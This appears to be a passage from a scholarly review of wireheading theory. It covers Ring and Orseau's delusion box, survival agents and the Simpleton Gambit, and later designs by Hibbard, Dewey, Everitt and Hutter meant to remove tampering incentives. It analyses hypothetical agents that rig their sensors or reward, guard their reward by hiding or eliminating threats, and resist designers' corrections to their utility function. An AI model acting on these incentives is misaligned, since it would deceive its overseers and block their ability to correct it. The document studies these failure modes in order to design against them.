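He was not certain that this would work. An AI might corrupt its goals by accident, through a bad update to its beliefs or a change whose effects it did not foresee. Tomasik had also heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves, and acknowledged that this might be more common than abstract reasoning suggests. He thought reinforcement learners would tend to keep exploiting a source of reward once they found it, unless they had something like boredom.

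Omohundro also did not think that refusing to wirehead would make an AI safe. Its designers would still have to specify what it should value, and he noted that even distinguishing a human being from inanimate matter takes a great deal of common sense. He pointed out that humans rebel against the "goal" of reproduction that their genes encoded so poorly.

### Machines that do not maximise utility

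Omohundro's argument also depends on whether real machines would become utility maximisers. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh accept that an AI could develop the drives he describes, but argue that he needs further assumptions to show that it probably would.

They give several reasons for doubt. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing power, so a real agent can only approximate the ideal, as Omohundro acknowledged. An agent with inconsistent preferences may also lose little in practice. The driver going round San Francisco Bay might notice the inconsistency after two laps, having lost only $30. An agent with many loosely defined values might even consider it dangerous to become a utility maximiser, because it would then ruthlessly sacrifice anything it had forgotten to include in its utility function. Agents in a group might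 also agree to remain less than fully rational for the sake of cohesion.

Armstrong and his co-authors use humans as possible counterexamples. Some people avoid becoming more rational, and some damage their minds for pleasure. They quote the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit make people fitter to act for Satan. A commenter objected that someone who gives up some reasoning ability for pleasure may be trading a useful tool for something they ultimately value, as people do when they spend money on a holiday. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that people maximise utility, but it does not help show that utility maximisers avoid wireheading, because on this account pursuing pleasure for its own sake is a rational choice.

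Doubts about utility maximisation weaken Omohundro's reassuring forecast that rational agents will reject counterfeit utility, as well as his alarming forecasts. A machine that never settles on a single utility function may not consistently protect its measurements. Armstrong and his co-authors also point out that any sequence of decisions can be explained as maximising some utility function. Even the rat at its lever could be described as maximising the number of times it presses. Calling an agent a utility maximiser is therefore not enough to predict whether it will wirehead.

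Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post, reads Omohundro's paper as claiming that existing kinds of AI are goal-seeking systems. This reading has some basis, since Omohundro included all the systems that speakers had discussed at the Memphis conference. But he said that these systems would converge on the same design through learning and self-improvement once they were sufficiently powerful, so a program that cannot model or change itself does not test his prediction.

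In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe Omohundro's arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the arguments could still be useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. Designers could explain how and why a particular AI would differ from the model. Designers who use the model as a reason to expect no wireheading would need to show that their AI plans according to a stable utility function, and that this function counts games won, not the number in the register.

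## The delusion box: Ring and Orseau's results of 2011

Omohundro had argued in ordinary language that whether an agent wireheads depends on its utility function. In 2011, Mark Ring of the Swiss research institute IDSIA and Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech used Hutter's mathematics to work out what four kinds of ideal agent would do if they could choose their own observations.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau concluded that three of the four agents would deceive themselves. They also concluded that the reward maximiser, once its code could be altered, would behave as though its only task was to survive. They therefore did not expect it to take its reward and stop, which is what "it will wirehead" can suggest.

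### An agent that chooses what it sees

At each step, the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*. Its history, *h*, is the full record of both. Like AIXI, the agent considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives each one a weight. ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that fit a history. Unlike AIXI, the agent need not give shorter programs more weight or seek reward.

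What it cares about is set by a utility function, u(h), which gives each history a number. A horizon function, w(t, k), determines how much the utility at a future step *k* counts when the agent is choosing at step *t*. The agent takes the action with the highest value, where:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over all observations o

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max(a) v(ha)

The upper line averages over what the agent might observe after action *a*. The lower line adds the utility of the history the agent has reached to the value of the best next action. |h| is the number of steps in that history.

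The four agents share these equations and differ only in what they put into them:

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward *r* in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Each step half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally |
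| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step *m* steps ahead |

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is highest when ρ(h) is small, which happens when the history has ruled out most of the worlds the agent once thought possible. The agent therefore seeks observations it could not have predicted.

Ring and Orseau then placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's sensors. The world produces an observation oᵉ, but the agent sees o = d(oᵉ), where *d* is a program that the agent writes. Each action ⟨d, aᵉ⟩ now combines an instruction to the box with an ordinary action in the outside world. At the start, *d* passes everything through unchanged. The outside world can neither read nor alter *d*. Everitt and Hutter's function *d*, which represented a rigged sensor in their chess example, comes from this paper.

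The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau thought it "likely" that an intelligent agent would find one. They introduced the idea with a milder failure, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything learns to drive in circles. This is specification gaming because the robot leaves its sensors alone, whereas an agent using the box changes the signal itself.

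### Honest work against a constant reward of 1

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Suppose the can-collecting robot plans 1,000 steps ahead and would receive an average reward of 0.5 per step from collecting cans. Its total reward would be 500 from collecting cans and 1,000 from altering its input, so it alters its input.

The robot may not be sure that the box exists. If it assigns this a probability *P*, using the box is worth at least *P* per step, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. Ring and Orseau compare this with a generous estimate of what honest work could bring. They suppose that it earns its usual average, r̄, in worlds with a box and a perfect 1 in worlds without one, which gives P · r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is certainly better when:

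P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For the can robot, r̄ is 0.5 and the threshold is two thirds. At *P* = 0.6, the box is worth at least 0.6 per step and honest work at most 0.7, so these limits don't show which the robot will choose. At *P* = 0.7, the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most 0.65, so the robot uses the box. A robot that earned 0.9 per step honestly would need to be about 91 per cent sure to reach its threshold.

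The robot would switch at these thresholds at the latest, and probably much earlier, because it could try the box for one step and return to work if nothing happened. It would give up half a point on the trial but gain about 500 if the box worked, so it should try the box if *P* is above roughly 0.1 per cent.

This result is among the closest in the paper to a proof because the inequality follows directly from the definitions, which also makes it unsurprising. *AIXIjs*, which simulated a similar choice, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the rational course for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

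However, the argument only works if the agent has discovered the box. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already made *P* as high as necessary. Orseau's earlier work gives some reason for caution about that assumption, because it provided a technique for proving that agents like AIXI can permanently stop trying certain actions. An agent that stopped exploring too early might never learn what its box could do.

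### Agents that blind themselves

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, even though it has no reward signal. Suppose the robot's goal is to see a full bin through its camera. Filling the bin would take 12 steps, while the box could produce a suitable series of pictures in 2. Success loses half its value with each step of delay, so filling the bin is worth at most 2⁻¹², or 1/4,096, while faking the pictures is worth at least a quarter of *P*. The robot therefore uses the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/1,024.

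The halving makes speed very important. If the real task took only 3 steps, the threshold would be one half, and if it took 2, the robot would have no reason under this argument to fake anything. Ring and Orseau again support their conclusion with an inequality, but it depends on this particular horizon function and on the agent having learned enough about the box.

The result also depends on defining the goal by observations alone. The goal of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker is for its inputs to match a pattern, so a photograph of a full bin taped over the camera would satisfy it completely. None of their four agents has the goal of the bin itself being full. The paper therefore does not refute Omohundro on this point, because his chess machine has utility over world states, though "goal-seeking agents use the delusion box" is easily mistaken for a claim about such agents.

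The prediction-seeking agent's goal is to predict its next input correctly, which it can achieve by making its inputs predictable. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the weight the agent gives to possible worlds, so the number of mistakes it needs to identify a world is about −log₂ of that world's starting weight. Suppose the true world starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and all the worlds containing a box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰. Identifying the true world could then take about 1,000 mistakes, while learning that there is a box would take only about 20. The agent can then program the box to show only zeros, after which it never makes another mistake.

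This argument is looser than those for the reward maximiser and the goal-seeker. Ring and Orseau roughly count errors and do not compare the expected values of using and avoiding the box. Their conclusion is plausible for an agent that scores a point for every correct prediction, however trivial. But a designer could easily have meant something more demanding by "good at prediction".

The reinforcement-learning agent, like AIXI with a rigged reward, can still see the world clearly. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, which Ring and Orseau thought made them more like human drug users. In terms of the earlier can robot example, the reinforcement-learning agent does something closer to pressing the test button, while the other two tape a picture over the camera.

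### Why knowledge is harder to fake

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it already knows what it has told the box to show. A film the agent chose is compatible with every world that contains a box, so with the same figures as before, watching it cannot bring ρ(h) below 2⁻²⁰. Observing the outside world could lower ρ(h) towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the agent prefers to look outside.

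In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that rewards are easily faked, but that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it would already know whatever it introduced. He was "not 100% sure", but suspected that seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial utility function with this protection against faking.

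Ring and Orseau's formal statement is more limited than that explanation suggests. They state that the *optimal* knowledge-seeking agent, which already knows which world it is in when it predicts the results of its actions, will not *consistently* use the box. They only say they expect an agent that has to learn about the world to behave similarly, and they allow that it may use the box now and then. In a separate paper, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proved that a learning agent of this type explores optimally in the long run for a certain class of horizon functions.

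Orseau acknowledged in 2013, however, that the agent worked only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always produce the same results. In a random environment, it could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever, which he accepted could well count as self-delusion. The delusion box would create the same problem if it could generate random numbers, because the agent would no longer know in advance what it would see. Orseau said that he, Tor Lattimore and Hutter were finishing a paper on a new version without this defect.

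A knowledge-seeker would also be an odd choice for most purposes. It would have no reason to collect cans, for example, except perhaps to learn what happens when it does. Ring and Orseau nevertheless suggested that such an agent "may be best suited" for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objected that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, and looked for a way to protect agents with a wider variety of goals.

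### From the equations to a machine

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs, though they say they give proofs where possible. Hibbard judged that their arguments were "not complete proofs though they are written formally". He also pointed out that the arguments do not rely on AIXI's preference for short programs, so giving the agent different initial beliefs would not avoid the problem.

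A different kind of utility function might keep an agent from using the delusion box. All four utility functions in the paper depend on the agent's history, and the agent can satisfy three of them with a history it has made up. Ring and Orseau conclude that those three agents are interested only in "some inner value" and not in the environment itself. That fairly describes the agents they defined, but it doesn't follow that no agent could value the environment. Hibbard replied by calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

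The agents also have unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau defend this choice because only an uncomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the theoretical limits of computable agents. That is reasonable for working out what an objective rewards. But a forecast also depends on how long a limited machine would take to find a way to alter its inputs, and whether it would find one before someone noticed it trying.

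Ring and Orseau's agents are not trained. Ring and Orseau write u(h) into the equation, and the agent maximises it from the first step. Their results therefore cannot show whether a trained robot would be the can-seeker, the shine-seeker or the points-planner described earlier. Only the points-planner resembles the reinforcement-learning agent in the table.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that approximating AIXI was "a very plausible way toward real-world AGI", because it would involve finding good models of the environment and planning with them. He contrasted this with Q-learning, a common method that learns how much reward each action brings without learning how the world works. By his account, then, the delusion box is relevant to real machines that plan, and the 2011 paper should not be read as a forecast for everything that engineers call reinforcement learning.

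### When the world can rewrite the agent

The agents so far have been immortal, meaning that their programs keep running whatever they do with the box, so using it puts them at no risk. Ring and Orseau then removed this protection by storing the agent's code inside the world, where both the agent and its surroundings could change it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the code.

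An action now has three parts: a program for the box, an action in the world, and a proposed new version of the agent's own code. The world returns an observation and the code that will run next, *c*, which may not be what the agent proposed. The value of an action becomes:

v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

Here h′ is the history after the new observation, and c(h′) is the action that the returned code would choose. The earlier equations assumed that the agent would make the best choice at every later step. Now the agent has to predict what its altered self would do, which may be foolish. It still judges the result by its original utility function, as Omohundro's chess machine did.

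For comparison, Ring and Orseau defined a *survival agent*, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is unchanged from the start and 0 otherwise.

They then considered a reinforcement-learning agent in a simplified case. Its code can only be the original program or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The agent can also still see what is happening in the world while the box rewrites its reward. If the original code is running, it sets the box to 1 and receives the maximum reward. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. A reward of 1 therefore arrives exactly when the original code is intact:

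| Code now running | Reward through the box | Survival agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Simpleton | 0 | 0 |

The reward maximiser and the survival agent get the same utility in every case and look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices. Under these conditions, the argument is nearly a proof, but it covers only the optimal version of the agent, which already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it "reasonable to assume" that a learning agent would behave similarly and match the survival agent in the limit. They also argue informally that the special case has a more general meaning for real-world reinforcement-learning agents.

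The result depends partly on the scale of the rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that rescaling the rewards could turn a suicidal AIXI-like agent into a self-preserving one. If the rewards in Ring and Orseau's example ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the best setting for the box would be 0, which is also what the simpleton gets. The agent would then have no reason to prefer its original code, even though the box was unchanged.

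The other agents are harder to classify. The prediction-seeker also loses its easy score if it becomes a simpleton, because the simpleton's observations would again come from the unpredictable world. It therefore has reason to survive, but using the box blinds it to threats, and looking outside causes prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma". The goal-seeker faces a similar conflict. Depending on its goal, it might find somewhere safe before using the box, pursue the goal without the box, or retreat into the box because working outside it was dangerous.

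The knowledge-seeker would also avoid being rewritten, because it needs its intelligence to go on learning. But Ring and Orseau argue that survival is not enough for it, using a related agent that scores a point for each surprise. A simpleton that always sees the same thing is never surprised, but an intact agent is not always surprised either. So this agent's utility, unlike the reward maximiser's, does not depend only on whether it survives intact. Ring and Orseau do not derive the full behaviour of the knowledge-seeker itself.

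### The Simpleton Gambit

The name "simpleton" comes from *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), a companion paper that the two presented at the same conference. In that paper, the environment could read the agent's code but not change it. The agent could change its own code, and the environment could respond to the changes. This let Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent would ever choose a modification that harmed it.

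Ring and Orseau's test case was the *Simpleton Gambit*. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way, on condition that the agent makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts if it believes the offer. If the belief is wrong, the agent ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

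With 1,000 steps left, the can robot would earn a total reward of 500 by working. If it accepts the simpleton gambit, it gets a reward of 1 per step, or 1,000 in total, if the offer is genuine and nothing if it is false. The robot should therefore accept if it thinks the offer is more than 50 per cent likely to be genuine. The threshold for trying the delusion box was only about 0.1 per cent because the robot could go back to work if the box failed, which it cannot do after becoming a simpleton.

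In the survival result, the same agent resists becoming a simpleton because a simpleton gets no reward there. With the delusion box, a simpleton gets the maximum reward, so the two conclusions are consistent. The reward maximiser keeps its intelligence and original code only when they bring more reward.

Accepting the gambit is not always wireheading, though. An agent that valued collected cans might agree to become a simpleton if its owners credibly promised to use the savings to collect twice as many, since it would still get what it wanted. The gambit therefore tests whether an agent would sacrifice its abilities, while the delusion box tests whether it would accept a false sign of success.

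The gambit is also an exception to goal preservation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later formalised the argument for goal preservation in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), their result requires an agent that judges the future by its current utility function, can predict how a modification will affect its behaviour, and has a utility function that does not itself favour self-modification. The gambit breaks the last condition by attaching the highest reward to the modification. The review adds that some common reinforcement learning methods do not meet the first two, so ordinary learning agents may modify themselves even without such a reward.

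### Stopping after the reward, or guarding it

Predicting that an agent will take control of its reward doesn't settle what it will do next. It might become passive, leaving its reward at the maximum and ignoring everything else, or it might keep acting in the world to make sure the reward stays there. An active agent could do much more damage than a passive one, because it might try to stop engineers from repairing it.

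As long as the agent's code is safe and the world cannot interfere with the box, a constant reward of 1 makes every action in the outside world equally good. The agent therefore has no reason to defend itself or to do anything in particular. Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that it breaks ties "lexicographically", which means it takes whichever action comes first in a list. Such an agent would probably look passive, but only because its designers assumed that nothing could take its reward away.

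Now suppose that at each step there is a 0.1 per cent chance of someone replacing the agent's code with the simpleton's. Over the next 1,000 steps, an agent that does nothing about this can expect a total reward of about 632. If it cuts the risk to 0.01 per cent, the expected total rises to about 952. It can protect itself, for instance by reinforcing the door, while still receiving the maximum reward, because its instruction to the box and its action in the world are separate parts of the same move.

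With the box, the agent has no reason to collect cans and can spend every outside action on staying intact. Yudkowsky had expected much the same of AIXI, which could lose its reward without anyone rewriting its code. Orseau made the related point in 2013 that even an agent whose mind is outside the world can foresee being "killed" if an anvil destroys its sensors and limbs.

Several kinds of agent would still be passive:

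- An agent with a very short planning horizon, like the steeply discounted variant of AIXI, has no reason to begin a slow defence.
- Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker can reach its goal only once. After the box has shown it the right pictures, its equation gives it no further utility to protect.
- An agent that accepts the Simpleton Gambit can no longer protect anything, and has to rely on the other side to keep paying.
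- An agent that does not realise that its hardware is vulnerable may neglect it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warned that an agent of this kind could tend towards very risky behaviour.

Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent guarding its reward might reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and they do not calculate which would be best. The agent therefore would not have to attack people, which makes their forecast milder than Yudkowsky's, in which AIXI reshapes everything within its reach.

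A survival agent may be timid. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's program for one step, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such a world likely enough, it never takes that action again. If the action later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent will not find out. Until someone tried to change its code, such an agent could look as passive as one that had lost interest in the world.

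## Agents redefined so that wireheading gains them nothing, 2011 to 2021

Ring and Orseau presented the delusion box at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. At the same conference, Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed an agent that would learn its values instead of maximising reward. Hibbard traces this line of work to 2009, when Schmidhuber concluded that an agent able to modify its own code would not choose a utility function incompatible with its current one.

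Between 2011 and 2021, researchers who had used Hutter's mathematics to describe wireheading also used it to design agents that would gain nothing from wireheading. They mostly changed what the agent maximises rather than trying to secure the reward channel, because they expected a capable enough agent to get round most safeguards.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responded to the delusion box by calculating utility in two steps. The agent uses its observations to learn a model of its environment, then scores each plan by what the model predicts about the world.

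In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter give a short formal version of the argument. They divide a state *s* into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else, which they call the inner state, š. For the can-collecting robot, š includes the bin and the cans, while the sensor condition records whether there is a photograph taped over the camera. If the utility of a state depends only on š, the value of an action is:

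V(a) = Σ B(š | a) · u(š), summed over all inner states š

The formula no longer includes the sensors, so the robot gains nothing by tampering with them. For example, taping up a photograph of a full bin is worth nothing, because the robot's model predicts that the bin behind it is empty.

A utility function that ranks states of the world does not by itself prevent wireheading, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter construct a function that gives each state whatever number the agent's sensors will report there. An agent with this function tampers with its sensors just as a reward maximiser would. Omohundro's chess machine that valued the number in its own register was an agent of this kind.

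A designer may fail to exclude the sensors completely. If rigging them can change a state's utility by at most ε, tampering can gain the agent at most ε. A robot that mistakenly gave the photograph half a can's worth of credit would not give up even one can to tape it up. Everitt and Hutter suggest getting a small ε by scoring a long description of the world piece by piece and adding the scores, so that a rigged sensor affects only a few pieces. This works only if the description has roughly the same layout as the world and the designers care about all parts of the world about equally. Owners who care only about one bin would break the second condition. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that he considered his own functions different in spirit, though they thought a similar argument applied to both.

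The utility function also has to identify the cans in a model that the agent has learned. Everitt and Hutter return to this problem in the 2021 revision of their paper on reward tampering, written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. They write the reward as R(B; Θ), where *B* is the agent's current belief about the world and Θ is the settings of the reward function. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its bin is full and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes the first number as the probability that the bin is full would then treat the bin as probably empty. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to stop its designers from retraining its model.

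The agent might also look for beliefs that the reward function scores incorrectly. If the robot's observations never show whether the bin is full, its beliefs won't either. Everitt and Hutter think the approach can work when the reward function scores beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. They point out that Hibbard had shown how the approach deals with the delusion box only in specific cases.

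They also consider a reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions as input. In one example, an agent in a small grid earns reward for diamonds in a goal area, but can cover its camera with pictures of diamonds. A function that rewarded the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping would remove any reason to use the pictures. However, a designer who already knows the right steps could program them directly.

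### A utility function the agent has to learn

Hibbard's approach leaves designers to specify a utility function, which is difficult for a vague goal such as making people happy. Dewey's agent, a *value learner*, instead considers many possible utility functions and uses evidence to judge which is right. In the notation used here, the value of an action is:

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(u | h) · u(h)

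The outer sum runs over the histories *h* that might follow the action, and the inner sum over the candidate utility functions *u*. P(u | h) is the probability that *u* is the right function, given everything the agent has done and observed in that history. The designers have to supply the rule for assigning this probability based on the evidence.

Suppose the robot can collect either 50 cans or 200 bottles in a shift. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owners want only cans and a 40 per cent chance that they want only bottles. Collecting cans is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, and collecting bottles 0.4 × 200 = 80. If it can ask the owners without losing time, asking is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 110, because it will collect the right items either way. The robot therefore asks, although nobody has told it to value asking.

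This works because the robot scores each possible future by what it would believe about its goal in that future. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong explanation of Dewey's design, argues that it does not permit wireheading in the traditional sense, although the robot does not judge changes to itself by its present utility function, as Omohundro's chess machine did when it rejected counterfeit utility. The rule P(u | h) determines in advance which actions and observations can change the agent's utility function. If the robot overwrote the file that recorded its owners' wishes, then under the rule, that need not count as evidence about what they wanted.

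But this protection depends on the rule P(u | h). The robot could play itself a recording of its owner saying "bottles". If the rule counts the recording as a real answer, playing it is worth 200, more than the 110 from asking. If the rule accounts for the robot having made the sound itself, the recording changes nothing and collecting bottles is still worth 80.

In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong observed that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent already has some values while it is learning others. Its existing values can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He considered the problem fully solvable for agents that use probabilities over utility functions.

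Armstrong proposed *conservation of expected ethics*, which Everitt and Hutter later adapted. Roughly, the agent should not be able to predict that an action will shift its beliefs about the right utility function in a particular direction. Asking the owners passes this test. The robot's belief in bottles has a 40 per cent chance of rising to 1 and a 60 per cent chance of falling to 0, so the average remains 0.4. Playing the recording fails because the robot knows beforehand that its belief will rise to 1.

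### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter's 2016 design, *value reinforcement learning*, applies this principle to an agent that learns from a reward signal. The reward is easy for people to provide, but the agent treats it as evidence about the true utility function. The value of an action is:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over *s*, *r* and *u*

B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will see reward *r* in state *s*, taking into account anything it has done to its sensors. C(u | s, r) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function once the agent has seen that reward.

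This formula alone does not prevent wireheading. If the agent takes a reward of *r* in state *s* at face value, it keeps only the utility functions that assign *s* the value *r*. The formula then reduces to the one for a reward maximiser, and Everitt and Hutter prove that the two agents make the same choices.

They illustrate the problem with a chess agent that can either keep the game neutral or lose it. A neutral position is worth 0. The agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that losing is worth 1. With an accurate sensor, losing has an expected value of −1/3. But the agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1, choosing its evidence to support a goal that is easier to achieve. Only the less likely utility function gives that reward for a loss, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values losing at 1.

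To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if it satisfies the following condition in every state it might lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward *r*

The left side is the agent's prediction of the reward it will see. The right side is the probability of that reward given the agent's current beliefs about what is valuable. With a rigged sensor, the agent is certain to see a reward of 1, but given its beliefs about losing, that reward has a probability of only one third. The two sides differ, so the agent is not allowed to take the action. Losing with an unrigged sensor is allowed but is worth only −1/3, so the agent keeps the game neutral.

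For the actions that remain, the value reduces to:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

Because the reward no longer appears in the formula, the agent cannot gain by arranging its rewards, though it can still learn from the ones it receives. The designers only need to be able to query the agent's two probabilities. They do not have to list every form of tampering, or inspect a neural network to find out whether it has altered its sensors.

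Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions. Rewards ran from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent estimated the probabilities of the ten functions from two states where the sensor was known to be accurate, then chose only among permitted actions. Under most settings, those actions led only to states with an accurate sensor.

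The experiment confirms that the algebra works in a small case, but it leaves out most of what would make tampering hard to detect. The agent could go directly to any state, and the researchers gave it two states with accurate sensors to start from. The theory covers only one action followed by one reward. It also requires the agent's two predictions of reward to agree exactly whenever its sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter left open how to ensure this and whether approximate agreement would be enough.

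The constraint also permits some tampering. An agent that expects a reward of 0 is allowed to use a sensor that always reports 0. It has no incentive to break its sensor this way, but the constraint does not prevent it from doing so by accident.

The problem is harder if the candidates include a utility function that values the reported reward itself. Every observation is consistent with that function, whether or not the agent has tampered with its sensors, so evidence can never rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent might initially assign this function too low a probability to affect its choices. Their constraint does not remove the ambiguity, which is the same as the one between AIXI's green button and its internal counter.

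### When an agent keeps its utility function

An agent with a well-designed utility function might still replace that function. In a companion paper from the same year, Everitt and colleagues imagine an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They ask what kind of agent would use the command.

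The value of an action *a* after history *h* has the general form:

Q(ha) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′)]

E is the expected value, h′ is the history after the action and the next observation, and V(h′) is the value of what follows. If the agent can modify itself, the designers must decide which utility function *u* refers to and whose choices determine V(h′). Everitt and colleagues compare three answers, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic.

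Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent normally earns an average of 0.6 per step by its original utility function, so continuing to play is worth 6. If it uses the command, it will choose moves arbitrarily from the next step on and earn only 0.1 per step by the original function.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to follow | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its new utility function | Its old or new policy | 10 |
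| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its old policy | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its new policy | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command because its new function will score every later step at 1. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep playing well, so it is indifferent to the command and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that its play will get worse and judges that result by its current function.

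Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but some of its other optimal policies are disastrous. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates the consequences of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

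This is a precise version of Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, but it does not show that the agent will avoid wireheading. In the chess example, the original utility function is the reward. A realistic agent would refuse to replace that function, but it might still reprogram the chessboard to give reward without a win. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover this case. They use "wireheading" only for corrupting evidence or reward that comes from outside the agent, and they treat it as separate from self-modification.

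The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. Ordinary learning does not count as a modification. An agent that updates its estimates by Q-learning still follows a single policy, because the policy specifies in advance how the agent will respond to every possible history.

Keeping the original utility function has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in that function. If the function was only a first estimate that the agent was supposed to improve, the agent may disable its own learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unpromising actions usually lowers expected utility.

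### Scoring the future by the present reward function

Schmidhuber had met a version of this problem by 2007, while designing a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including its reward function. His solution was for the program to evaluate simulated futures with the reward function it had while planning. Everitt and Hutter call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. At step *k*, it replaces the first of these sums with the second:

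Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over future steps *t*

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over future steps *t*

Sₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, and Θₜ stands for the reward function's settings at that step. The upper formula would reward the can robot for making an empty bin count as 1,000 cans, but the lower one would not.

The design removes a reason to change the reward function, but it does not correct mistakes already in it. If the present function awards 1,000 points for pressing the leftover test button, a simulated press will also score 1,000, and the robot will still press the button.

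Everitt and Hutter analyse such incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to change something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. For an ordinary reward maximiser, one such path runs through the future settings of its reward function. Current-RF optimization removes the direct link between those settings and the reward. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

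The reward function's future settings may still matter indirectly, because they can affect what the agent does later, and those actions affect the world and therefore the reward calculated by the present function. An agent that takes this into account will try to preserve its reward function, as Omohundro predicted. Everitt and Hutter compare it with an agent that plans as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions, even if someone is about to change it.

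In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also alter the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. Everitt and Hutter work out what the best policy would be for each design:

- The ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings so that it earns reward for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
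- The agent that foresees the effects of a changed reward function avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks.
- The agent that ignores those effects neither avoids the user nor alters the settings. It ends up collecting diamonds.

The design that gives the intended result works by making the agent plan on a false assumption about its own future. The agent will not protect its reward function from accidents, and it may undo its own work when the function changes. For example, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter therefore think the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

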